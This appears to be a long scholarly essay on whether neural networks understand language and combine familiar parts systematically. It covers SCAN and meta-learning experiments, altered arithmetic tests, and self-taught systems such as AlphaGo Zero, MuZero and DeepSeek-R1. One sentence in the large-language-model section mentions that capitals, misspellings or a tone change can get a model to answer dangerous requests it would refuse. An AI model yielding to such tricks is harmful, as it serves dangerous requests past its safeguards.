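According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière think referential grounding matters most, and that some models trained only on language have it through a history of causal relations with the world. They also think training on people's ratings of a model's answers can strengthen this connection. This makes sense, since raters who know about elephants can reward true statements about them. But Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that the models therefore understand language, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what successful reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding.

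*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues, by contrast, that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. People had already connected their words to the world, by handling things and answering to one another for what they said, before a model was trained on those words. On this account, models add nothing to that grounding and can only weaken it by making things up.

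Both sides trace the connection between a model's words and the world back through people, but they disagree about whether an inherited connection counts. Most people's use of "Napoleon" is also inherited, since nobody alive has met him, though their other words rest on their own experience. Cameras would bring a model closer to what Harnad wanted, but they wouldn't satisfy Searle, who thought a camera would only send more uninterpreted digits into his Chinese room.

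*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) offers another defence of machines. A Chinese speaker could ask the room for the sum of any two numbers, and no finite book can list every sum, so the rule book must contain a method of addition. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines that the room looks up stored replies. But Searle could accept it and say that he would be following the method without knowing that he was adding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes researchers as still deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read and write.

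### Which objections would limit what a network can do

Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't limit what a network can do, because he assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. If he is right, a network could translate a novel or discover a theorem and still understand nothing. His later work tied meaning closely to consciousness, and a network's results are unlikely to settle whether it is conscious. The claim that a network running on a computer is really a symbol system doesn't limit performance either, since the two kinds of machine can compute the same functions.

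Searle's view affects who should get credit for what a network finds. He argued that symbols have no meaning of their own, so an observer could read the Chinese room's symbols as chess moves or stock-market predictions. If so, a network never arrives at its own way of dividing up a problem, because any meaning in its states comes from the people who interpret them. But observers can't choose any reading they like, because someone who read the room's replies as chess moves would soon find illegal ones, whereas someone who read them as Chinese could keep making sense of replies to new questions. If a reading keeps predicting what the system does, we can learn something about the system from it, even if the system is not conscious.

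A lack of grounding could limit a network's performance if experience supplies information that text leaves out. A model trained only on text might reproduce every published fact about sofas and still misjudge whether one will fit round the bend in a staircase. Researchers can test for such failures and check whether training on images or physical practice removes them. If it does, the limit came from the training data rather than from the use of a network.

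## Whether networks combine familiar parts systematically

Researchers can test directly for compositional generalisation, the ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks would lack. They teach a network some words and rules, hold back certain combinations, and check whether it handles those combinations correctly. Scores have ranged from nearly perfect to nearly zero, sometimes for networks of the same design.

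### Behaviour and its explanation

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of systematic behaviour. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests offered in response measure only the behaviour.

Passing a test is evidence of structured representations only if there is no easier way to pass it. Vegner and colleagues give an example from animal psychology. To find out whether animals understand "same" and "different", researchers showed them two matching shapes and had them choose between another matching pair and a mismatched pair. Later experiments found that some animals could do this by responding to how much variety a set of items contained, without comparing the items.

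Hadley distinguished three levels of difficulty for tests of systematic behaviour. A *weakly systematic* learner can understand new sentences as long as each word is in a position it occupied during training. A *quasi-systematic* learner can also do this inside embedded clauses. A *strongly systematic* learner can handle a word in a position it never occupied during training, as people do when they learn a new noun as the object of a sentence and then use it as the subject.

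### The SCAN commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and carry a pattern of activity from each word to the next. The task, called SCAN, was to translate commands into actions. "Jump left" means LTURN JUMP, and "jump twice after walk" means WALK JUMP JUMP. Thirteen words and a simple grammar produce 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs and trained nearly all of them five times in each experiment.

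The best network got 99.8% of commands right when tested on a random fifth held back from training. One design scored about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands. But these tests required only weak systematicity, because the parts of each new command had appeared in similar commands during training.

In a harder test, the networks trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions and then had to carry out commands that needed 24 to 48. The best design scored 20.8%. Supplying the correct number of actions raised its score to 60.2%, so part of the problem was that it ended its output at the wrong point.

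In the test closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, Lake and Baroni left every combination containing a particular command out of the training data. The networks were trained many times on "jump" by itself, and on "walk", "run" and "look" in all kinds of combinations. They then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". The best design scored 1.2%. When the command left out was "turn left", the best score was 90.3%.

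The difference comes from the training data. The networks had been trained to combine LTURN with other actions, because it is also part of the answer to "walk left", but they had produced JUMP only in answer to "jump". Even the successful networks made mistakes that are hard to imagine a person making. One correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter command "jump right and turn left".

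Lake and Baroni accepted that the "jump" test may have been unfair, since nothing in the training data showed that "jump" was the same kind of word as "walk". So they added some combinations containing "jump" to the training data. The best network scored 38.3% on the remaining combinations when eight were added, and 88.4% when 32 were added. If the network had been learning a rule that applied to any verb, a few examples should have been enough.

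*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response to the SCAN experiments, argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily require strong generalisation. Vegner and colleagues report its finding that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a later experiment in which convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but still made unsystematic errors. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a large improvement from an architecture that processes the arrangement of words separately from their meanings, so the designers had supplied a good part of the structure themselves.

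### Practice on many small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard transformer architecture and changed the training. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, gives a network practice at learning many small languages, so that it becomes better at learning new ones. The test language had words for coloured circles and words that combine them. This is one possible version:

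| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |

"Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it. The learner sees examples of these rules but sees "zup" (yellow) only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN. It must then work out a query such as "zup fep kiki wif", where "wif" means green. "Zup fep" gives three yellows and "kiki" puts the green first, so the answer is green yellow yellow yellow.

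Training goes as follows:

1. A program invents a language by assigning colours to four words at random and generating three rules for combining them.
2. It produces a set of worked examples in that language, along with queries.
3. The network receives the examples and a query together as one long input, and writes a sequence of colours.
4. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to make the correct sequence more likely.
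5. The process repeats with another language, in which "dax" might mean blue or might be a rule.

Lake and Baroni used 100,000 of these languages. Because the words' meanings change from one language to the next, the network gains little from memorising what "dax" means. It does better if it learns to infer the meanings from the examples and combine them. After training, the network handles a new language by in-context learning.

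Lake and Baroni wrote that the network's systematicity comes from the data and is not inherent in the architecture. Although they built in no rules for combining words, they designed the training to reward the network for combining them correctly.

### The comparison with people

Twenty-five people learned the test language from 14 examples, which stayed on the screen while they answered ten queries. They gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied. About a quarter of their errors came from translating each word into one circle, as if "fep" were a colour too.

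The most systematic of ten trained networks got every query right when it gave its most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni sampled from its range of answers, it scored 82.4%, close to the human figure. But they had included human-like errors in its training, at about the rate people made them, so the similar scores show that a network can learn to imitate human performance on this task, not that it would make the same mistakes without being trained on them. Word-for-word translations made up 56.3% of its errors, a larger share than for people.

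They also returned to SCAN, this time changing the meanings of words during training to give the network similar practice.

| SCAN test | Level of systematicity, according to Vegner and colleagues | Best recurrent network, 2017 | Meta-trained transformer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | Weak | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| New combinations with "jump" | Strong, without embedding | 1.2% | 99.78% |
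| Longer action sequences | At least quasi-systematic | 20.8% | 0% |

The same transformer with ordinary training got more than 99% of the "jump" commands wrong, so practice with changing word meanings, rather than the newer architecture, made the difference. But it didn't help with longer sequences. The network also failed every item in three tests of new sentence structures from another benchmark, COGS. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning alone would not prepare a standard network for problems unlike those it had practised.

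Test scores can also depend on details unrelated to systematicity. Vegner and colleagues describe a revised version of COGS that represents the same meanings in a slightly different notation. The same models did much better on new sentence structures in this version than in the original.

### A hundred new queries

Lake and Baroni said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree, partly because the experiments test behaviour and do not explain why the training should guarantee systematicity. They also found that the network often fails to behave systematically. They tested a version trained only on correct answers, so it had not been taught to make these errors.

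They kept Lake and Baroni's test grammar and examples but generated 100 new queries at random. They ran each query with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 queries, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

One query that the network sometimes got right had the form "dax *surround* zup *after* zup *thrice*", with English words here replacing the invented rule words. The answer is three zups, then dax zup dax. The network answered correctly for 46% of the assignments, or 70% if we also accept a second way of grouping the words. It scored 62% when the colour it had seen only in isolation was green, and 16% when that colour was yellow. It had no such trouble when the first word of the query was "zup" instead of "dax".

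Brenden Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the order of the examples might be lowering accuracy. When they shuffled the examples, accuracy rose from 46% to 64%. But the order has no bearing on what the words mean, so it shouldn't affect a systematic learner.

They also changed the rule "repeat three times" to "repeat *n* times". The network could learn the rule only for values of *n* from 2 to 8, and it became less accurate as *n* increased. Lake and Baroni's training rules had always produced between two and eight circles, and longer outputs were rarer. The network had never had to write a ninth circle, which perhaps excuses its failure at nine, but its failure at one is much harder to excuse because it only had to write the colour once. When *n* was outside this range, the network could not even copy an answer from its own examples.

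Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks on different mixtures of rules. One network's training included rules with outputs shorter and longer than four, but none with outputs of length four. It could not reliably learn "repeat four times" afterwards.

The failures at one and nine fit the limit that Lake and Baroni had already acknowledged. The results on the 100 queries are more damaging, because the network had practised the kinds of words and rules in those queries. The retraining experiment comes closest to testing an explanation. If this training reliably taught a network a general rule for repeating things, leaving out one number should make little difference.

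In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) had found similar problems when they examined 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had held back to monitor training. Of these, 179 shared their combination of rules with a training language, if you ignore which words and colours were used. The network could therefore have done well on most of the 200 by recognising a familiar set of rules and filling in the new labels. This objection doesn't apply to the language used in the human comparison, because Lake and Baroni made sure that no training language matched it under any relabelling.

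On the held-back language where it did worst, the network answered only 41% of queries correctly. It kept treating the word for "twice" as "thrice". The only example of "twice" also contained "thrice" and showed six circles, so a careful reader could work out that "twice" doubled the three. Woydt and colleagues seem to have tested the version trained on human-like errors, so it may have learned some of its mistakes. They argue that consistent errors like this one are less serious than erratic ones, because a learner that misunderstands a rule may still apply its own version systematically. They think a network should be able to check a proposed rule against the examples and revise it, which Lake and Baroni's network had no opportunity to do.

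### Large language models

A large language model gets some of the same practice without anyone arranging it, because its training text contains countless tasks in which the context determines what to do with a word. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, think this helps explain why language models combine ideas better than earlier networks did. A language model can prove in the style of Shakespeare that there are infinitely many primes, and image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* provides more controlled evidence that in-context learning can be compositional. After meta-learning, a network in that experiment could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, it also learned better when similar trials were grouped in blocks.

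Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that image generators sometimes give a property to the wrong object or leave things out when a description lists many attributes. Capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone can also lead a language model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. They conclude that networks are still less compositional than people, but the gap is smaller than ever.

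Woydt and colleagues are less optimistic, arguing that neural networks have not yet learned systematic compositional abilities and that hybrid systems may be a better way to achieve them. But most of their new evidence comes from Lake and Baroni's network, which has only about 1.4 million weights. Its failures are weak evidence about a language model with a million times as many. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that GPT-4 scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but GPT-4 dates from 2023.

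Strong systematicity is also hard to test in a language model, because the tester must know that a word never appeared in a certain position in the training data, and nobody can easily check this for trillions of tokens. A proof about primes in Shakespeare's style is probably new as a whole, but the model was trained on both the proof and many imitations of Shakespeare. Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to networks trained specially for the purpose.

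### Altered arithmetic problems

Another approach takes problems that models can already solve and changes details that shouldn't matter. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school arithmetic questions into templates and made 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models. Most did worse on the new versions than on the originals, which may have been in their training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers had more effect than changing the names.

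They also stressed how much each model's score varied across the 50 sets of questions. For one model, Gemma2-9B, the best and worst sets were more than 12 percentage points apart. This isn't as surprising as it sounds. If a solver has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

Across 50 sets, luck alone would typically put the best and worst scores about 18 points apart. So the spread shows that models sometimes solve one version of a problem and miss another, but random slips could explain all of it. The fall in average scores is better evidence, since random slips would affect the original questions just as much.

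Adding irrelevant information reduced accuracy the most. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Questions like this reduced the accuracy of one small model by more than 65%. Putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt usually didn't help much.

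Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. This is plausible for the kiwi problem, because school problems that mention a few unusual items often require subtracting them. But a person might make the same mistake by assuming that the question mentioned the small kiwis for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a pupil who understood the mathematics would not be expected to show such variation, but they didn't report testing any pupils.

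These results are also for models from 2024 or earlier. The gold-medal olympiad scores of 2025 are hard to reconcile with a general inability to reason, but they don't show that the problem with irrelevant information has gone away, because olympiad questions rarely include any.

### Long puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compared models that write out long chains of reasoning with similar models that answer more directly, using puzzles that can be made harder by adding pieces. The direct models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on hard ones.

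In the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle of this kind, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The same simple procedure works for any number of discs, but *n* discs require at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 4,095 for twelve.

If a solver knows the procedure and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, but doesn't notice its slips, its probability of a perfect solution with ten discs is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. With twelve discs, it is less than 2%. A score that counts only perfect solutions can therefore collapse as discs are added, even if the solver's grasp of the procedure stays the same. A conventional program would make no errors, so the collapse does show a difference between the solver and a symbol system, but the difference may be in reliability rather than in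 knowledge of the procedure.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that limits on output length caused some of the failures and that some puzzles had no solution. Failing an unsolvable puzzle can't show that a model reasons badly. The comment also recommends letting models express solutions in other ways. A model could write a short program for the Tower of Hanoi, for example, instead of listing thousands of moves. This would be a fairer test of whether it has learned the procedure, though someone who needs the moves carried out would still want to know how often the model gets them wrong.

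### Whether human lapses excuse machine lapses

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which is what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from productivity relied on this distinction, and a defender of networks can use it too. If a person who gets a fifth of the queries wrong still has systematic competence, a network that makes mistakes may also have it.

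We can't tell from errors alone whether a network is able to combine familiar parts systematically. Vegner and colleagues compare this to testing young children, who may fail a task because they are distracted or uninterested. They cite a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and others in which a transformer failed on new combinations even though researchers could read the information it needed from its activations. The transformer had part of what it needed for systematic behaviour but wasn't using it, since it succeeded when an added component passed that information on explicitly.

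But the defender has to say what is interfering with the competence, and performance should improve when that interference is removed. This defence is strong for a language model that fails to list 4,095 moves but writes a correct program for producing them. It is much weaker for Lake and Baroni's network. Repeating a colour once puts no strain on memory, and nothing about yellow makes it harder to combine with other colours. Shuffling the examples removed one source of interference, but more than a third of the answers were still wrong.

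I think this is enough to reject the claim that the network is perfectly systematic. It is harder to say whether the network is less systematic than people. Lake and Baroni gave their participants only ten queries, which did not include those that Goodale and Mascarenhas later found difficult for the network. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better on the new queries, and fully expect that someone who had seen rules for repeating a colour three times and five times would have no difficulty with four. They are probably right, but they didn't test any people.

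## What designers still supply when a system teaches itself

Lake and Baroni wrote the program that generated their network's practice languages, but some systems generate their own practice. These systems are a good test of the Dreyfus brothers' claim that a restricted network shows only the intelligence its designer built in. In 1992 the brothers discussed networks that would learn from the success or failure of their own responses, and thought it was too early to judge them. DeepMind has since come close to running this test with a series of game-playing programs, built between 2015 and 2019, each with less human help than the one before.

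### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and try to surround territory. The original AlphaGo started from human play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that one of its networks learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning, while another learned to predict who would win. People also gave the program hand-made features of the position. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

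AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It started with random weights and repeated this cycle:

1. The network receives a position and produces a probability for each move, along with an estimate *v* of the result, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win.
2. A tree search tries out 1,600 continuations. It favours moves that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried.
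3. The program picks a move according to how often the search visited it, and plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. The rules determine the winner, recorded as *z* = 1 or −1 from each player's point of view.
5. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to bring *v* closer to *z*, and the network's move probabilities **p** closer to the search's probabilities **π**. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, it reduces (z − v)² − **π** · log **p**.

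Suppose the network gives an opening move a probability of 0.05, but the search keeps finding that the move leads to good positions, so it spends 800 of its 1,600 visits there. The training target for that move is then 0.5. The next version of the network will rate the move more highly, which gives the next search a better starting point. The designers chose to have the program evaluate moves by looking ahead, though they never told it that this move was good.

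After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. During training, it rediscovered standard corner sequences from professional play and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design to predict experts' moves. This network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of self-play.

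These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a network has only the intelligence its designer built in, because the team could not have built in corner sequences that no one knew.

Self-play also reduces the Dreyfus brothers' other worry, that a fixed set of examples leaves a network's answers to new cases undetermined. If AlphaGo Zero generalises badly and plays a poor move, its equally strong opponent may exploit the mistake, and the game becomes a training example. The program can get a result for any position it reaches, but it still gets no correction for positions that neither side steers towards.

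### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same network design and almost the same settings for all three games, though they trained a separate network for each. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero did not use the fact that a Go position keeps its value when someone rotates or reflects the board. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a general approach to these games could also be strong.

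AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), replaced the rules in its search with a learned model for all three tasks. One part of the network turns the current position into a list of numbers, a second predicts how that list changes after a possible move, and a third estimates from the new list which moves are promising and who will win. Training requires these numbers only to support accurate predictions, not to describe the board.

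| System | What the team removed | What people still supplied | Measured strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015–16 | Nothing yet: it used expert games and hand-made features | Board encoding, network design, tree search, rules, win signal | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Expert games and hand-made features | Stones on a grid, network design, tree search, rules, board symmetries, win signal | Beat the Lee Sedol version 100–0 |
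| AlphaZero, 2017 | Board symmetries and most tuning for particular games | Encodings of positions and moves, network design, tree search, rules, result of the game | Chess: 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish. Shogi: 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo. Go: 60–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |
| MuZero, 2019 | Rules inside the search | Encodings, network design, tree search, legal moves in the current position, rewards and results | Matched AlphaZero in the board games, and slightly exceeded it in Go. Atari: median score about 20 times that of human testers |

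All four programs practised in the real game. MuZero could plan without the rules, but the software that ran its games still enforced them.

Some of the remaining choices affected the program's strength much more than others. Silver and colleagues measured strength in Go on the Elo scale, where a 200-point advantage means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero's final version, trained for 40 days, rated 5,185, but its network rated only 3,055 without search. In a separate comparison, a newer network design added more than 600 points, and combining the two networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master, which had the same design and learning method but also used expert games and hand-made features, rated 4,858. Leaving out human knowledge of Go therefore seems not to have weakened the program in the end, while knowledge of how to build networks and search programs made it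 much stronger.

The exact encoding of moves mattered less. AlphaZero's designers first represented a chess move by its starting square and a direction or type of move, then tried a plain list of moves. Training was slightly slower with the list, but the system ended up almost equally strong. Unlike the past-tense network's encoding of words, both chess encodings kept every move distinct, so training could make up for their differences.

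### Marcus on innateness

Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, or as a blank slate. Marcus (2018) disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. He treated a system's abilities as a function of its built-in algorithms, representations and knowledge, and its experience. A true blank slate would have no built-in representations or knowledge, and only the barest minimum of built-in algorithms.

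AlphaGo Zero's programmers supplied the tree search, the rules, the shape of the board and the use of its symmetries. They also used convolution, since the same pattern of stones can appear anywhere on the board. Most of the team knew Go well, and one member, Fan Hui, had been European champion. Marcus considered the program a hybrid and therefore evidence for the kind of system he had been recommending.

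He also compared it with DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves, and had no tree search. He took this as a sign that each class of problem needs its own innate machinery, and he expected a system that could handle both board games and Atari to need more of it than either program had.

MuZero is the best reply to this part of Marcus's argument. It learned board games and Atari games with one algorithm, and it had less built-in knowledge of the board games than AlphaZero. But it kept convolution and tree search, and Marcus had called search the most important difference between the Go and Atari programs. Its designers also adjusted it for particular games. In chess, they gave the network the last 100 positions instead of eight so that it could predict draws correctly. They could only have known to do this because they knew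 the rules about draws.

Marcus is clearly right that none of these programs was a blank slate. But this doesn't show that the Dreyfus brothers' claim was right, because tree search contains no information about which Go moves are good. The same search also worked for chess, shogi and dozens of video games, so it wasn't intelligence for a single context.

Marcus's points about flexibility are more damaging. A Go player can try to lose, or say whether the board is symmetrical, without relearning the game. Marcus doubted that the trained program could do either, or play on a board of another size, without retraining. The Dreyfus brothers' complaint about adapting to other contexts therefore applied to each trained network in the series, even though the training method was general.

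### Why trial and error needs a cheap world

A learner that is told only whether it won or lost at the end of a game gets little information from each game, so it needs to play a great many. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. A person playing one game an hour without stopping would need about 5,000 years to play that many. For each Atari game, MuZero trained for 12 hours on 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

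Software makes this possible because it can run many copies of a game at once, faster than real time, and restart them easily. A robot that learns to carry boxes by trial and error can only practice in real time. It may also break things, and someone has to put the boxes back. Engineers therefore often train robots in a simulator, a program that imitates the robot and its surroundings.

Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped that MuZero would lead to uses where no perfect simulator exists. A learned model removes the need for a simulator during planning, but the system still needs enough experience to learn the model. A version of MuZero that reused its old games trained on 200 million frames per Atari game, or about 39 days of play, instead of 20 billion. Its median score was about seven times that of human testers, compared with about 20 times for the version trained on more frames. Needing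 less play makes the system far more practical, but 39 days of trial and error would still be too much for most robots.

Whoever writes the simulator decides what can happen, what the learner can observe and do, when an attempt ends and what earns a reward. If the boxes in a simulated warehouse never crumple, perhaps because the programmer didn't think of it, a robot can't learn there that cardboard needs a gentle grip, however long it practises.

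The rules of Go define the whole game, but AlphaGo Zero's designers still made a decision about how to determine the winner. People often stop a game before every boundary is settled and agree on the score. A program may also stop in an unfinished position, but the usual scoring rules don't give a definite result for such positions. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with the Tromp-Taylor rules instead, and switched to Chinese rules for its matches.

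A simulator limits what a system can discover, but Turing's reply to Lovelace implies that the simulator's author may not foresee everything that follows from its rules.

### Rewards from an answer checker

Language models can also learn by trial and error if a program can check their answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a model already trained on text and rewarded it for correct answers to questions in mathematics, programming and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this training raised the score of the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary school students. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%, which is higher than the average human competitor's.

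For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does following the required format, with the reasoning first and the answer after it. Training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 answers are correct and all of them follow the format, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Nobody grades the reasoning itself. During training, the model wrote longer solutions, checked its work more and tried alternative approaches. It also began using the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step.

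DeepSeek presents this as the model developing its own ways of reasoning. That is partly true, since no one gave it worked solutions at this stage. But the model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, which includes examples of people noticing mistakes and starting again. The designers also limited the length of its answers, and according to *DeepSeek-R1*, performance and answer length both jumped when they raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Elsewhere, though, the company attributes the growth in length solely to the model's own adaptation.

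The formula also shows why the earlier training was necessary. If all 16 answers are wrong, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. A network with random weights would write gibberish and almost never get an answer right. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because a game of Go produces a winner even when both sides play badly.

R1-Zero succeeded when its output matched answers or passed tests that people had supplied. DeepSeek's developers also wanted readable reasoning, which the checker did not measure. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added examples of more natural reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly reduced performance, but they kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

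### Problems that the model sets itself

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which a pretrained language model both writes and answers the questions, all of which are about short computer programs. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the model might have to work out the output for 3, find an input that gives 7, or write the program after seeing that 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 5.

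The model proposes a task and the system runs the code to find the correct answer, so no person writes the questions or the answers. The system rejects programs that don't run, programs that might be unsafe, and programs that can give different results for the same input, since those have no single answer to check. It stores the accepted tasks and uses some of them as examples when it asks the model for new ones.

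The designers let the model choose its own problems, but only within limits they set. They chose the three kinds of task and the tests that a proposal must pass, and the programming language determines which answers are correct. The model can invent a program that no one has thought of, but it can't practise on a vague question about history, because running code wouldn't show whether the answer was right.

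### Learning rules that were themselves learned

In all of these systems, people wrote the rule that turns experience into new weights. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that learned that rule too. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had already sought to discover both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. In the 2025 work, a population of agents practised in many environments, and their combined experience improved the rule by which each agent learned.

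The resulting rule outperformed every existing rule on the Atari benchmark, according to the abstract in Briefly's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. It led agents to predict things that Oh and colleagues had not specified, such as when a large reward was coming and how varied the agents' future choices would be. *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the article, reports that the rule also worked in games outside its training, including NetHack, and that a second rule, learned from a wider range of environments, was stronger.

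The Dreyfus brothers listed the learning rule among the things designers choose, so this does reduce the designers' share. But people still wrote the procedure that improved the rule, and they chose the environments, whose rewards determined which rules counted as better. The second rule's greater strength is evidence that the choice of environments matters.

### Experience and imitation

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton argued in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) that AI systems will learn mostly from their own experience, because training on human data can't take them far beyond what people already know. Silver and colleagues had made a similar case in the AlphaGo Zero paper, where they warned that expert data are expensive and sometimes unavailable, and that even reliable data may limit a system that learns by copying. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo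 Zero*, wrote that the program was strong because it wasn't constrained by the limits of human knowledge.

Sutton criticises language models on the same grounds, because they imitate people. They learn to predict what a person would probably write, not what would happen if someone followed their advice, and nothing that happens afterwards corrects them. A Go program, by contrast, learns from the results of its moves.

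The Go experiments support this criticism, since the network that only imitated experts lost to the one that taught itself. But R1-Zero, which learned from the results of its attempts, could only begin because imitation had already made it right some of the time. Imitating people may limit a system that does nothing else, but it can also make trial and error possible.

Silver and Sutton wanted rewards to come from measurable effects in the world. If someone asked for help getting fit, they would choose the goal, and the system could track progress using their heart rate, sleep and daily steps. Someone, or some other system, would still have to decide how many steps are worth an hour of sleep. In Go the reward is for winning, which is the goal itself, but fitness measurements can improve without the person becoming healthier.

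### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions. It tests whether a system can work out each game's controls, rules and goal by experimenting. The score depends on how many levels the system completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference lay in the harness, the software that passes information between a model and the game. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness used OpenAI's own methods for managing context, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories instead of dropping the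 oldest parts.

The two headline scores also came from different reasoning settings. With both at the maximum, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, a gap of about 36 points. With reasoning effort set to "none", they were 35.2% and 96.7%.

These gaps measure how much the extra memory helped this model. OpenAI's engineers deserve credit for that improvement because they designed the memory. But the memory contained no information about the games, so the gaps don't measure how much of the solution people supplied.

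The 62.7% score also reflects decisions by ARC Prize's staff, who designed the standard harness and chose what it would keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, although the model had been trained with that reasoning available. Restoring the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Similar memory settings still left this weaker model far from a perfect score, so Astra needed both its training and its memory, although its results come from a different set of games.

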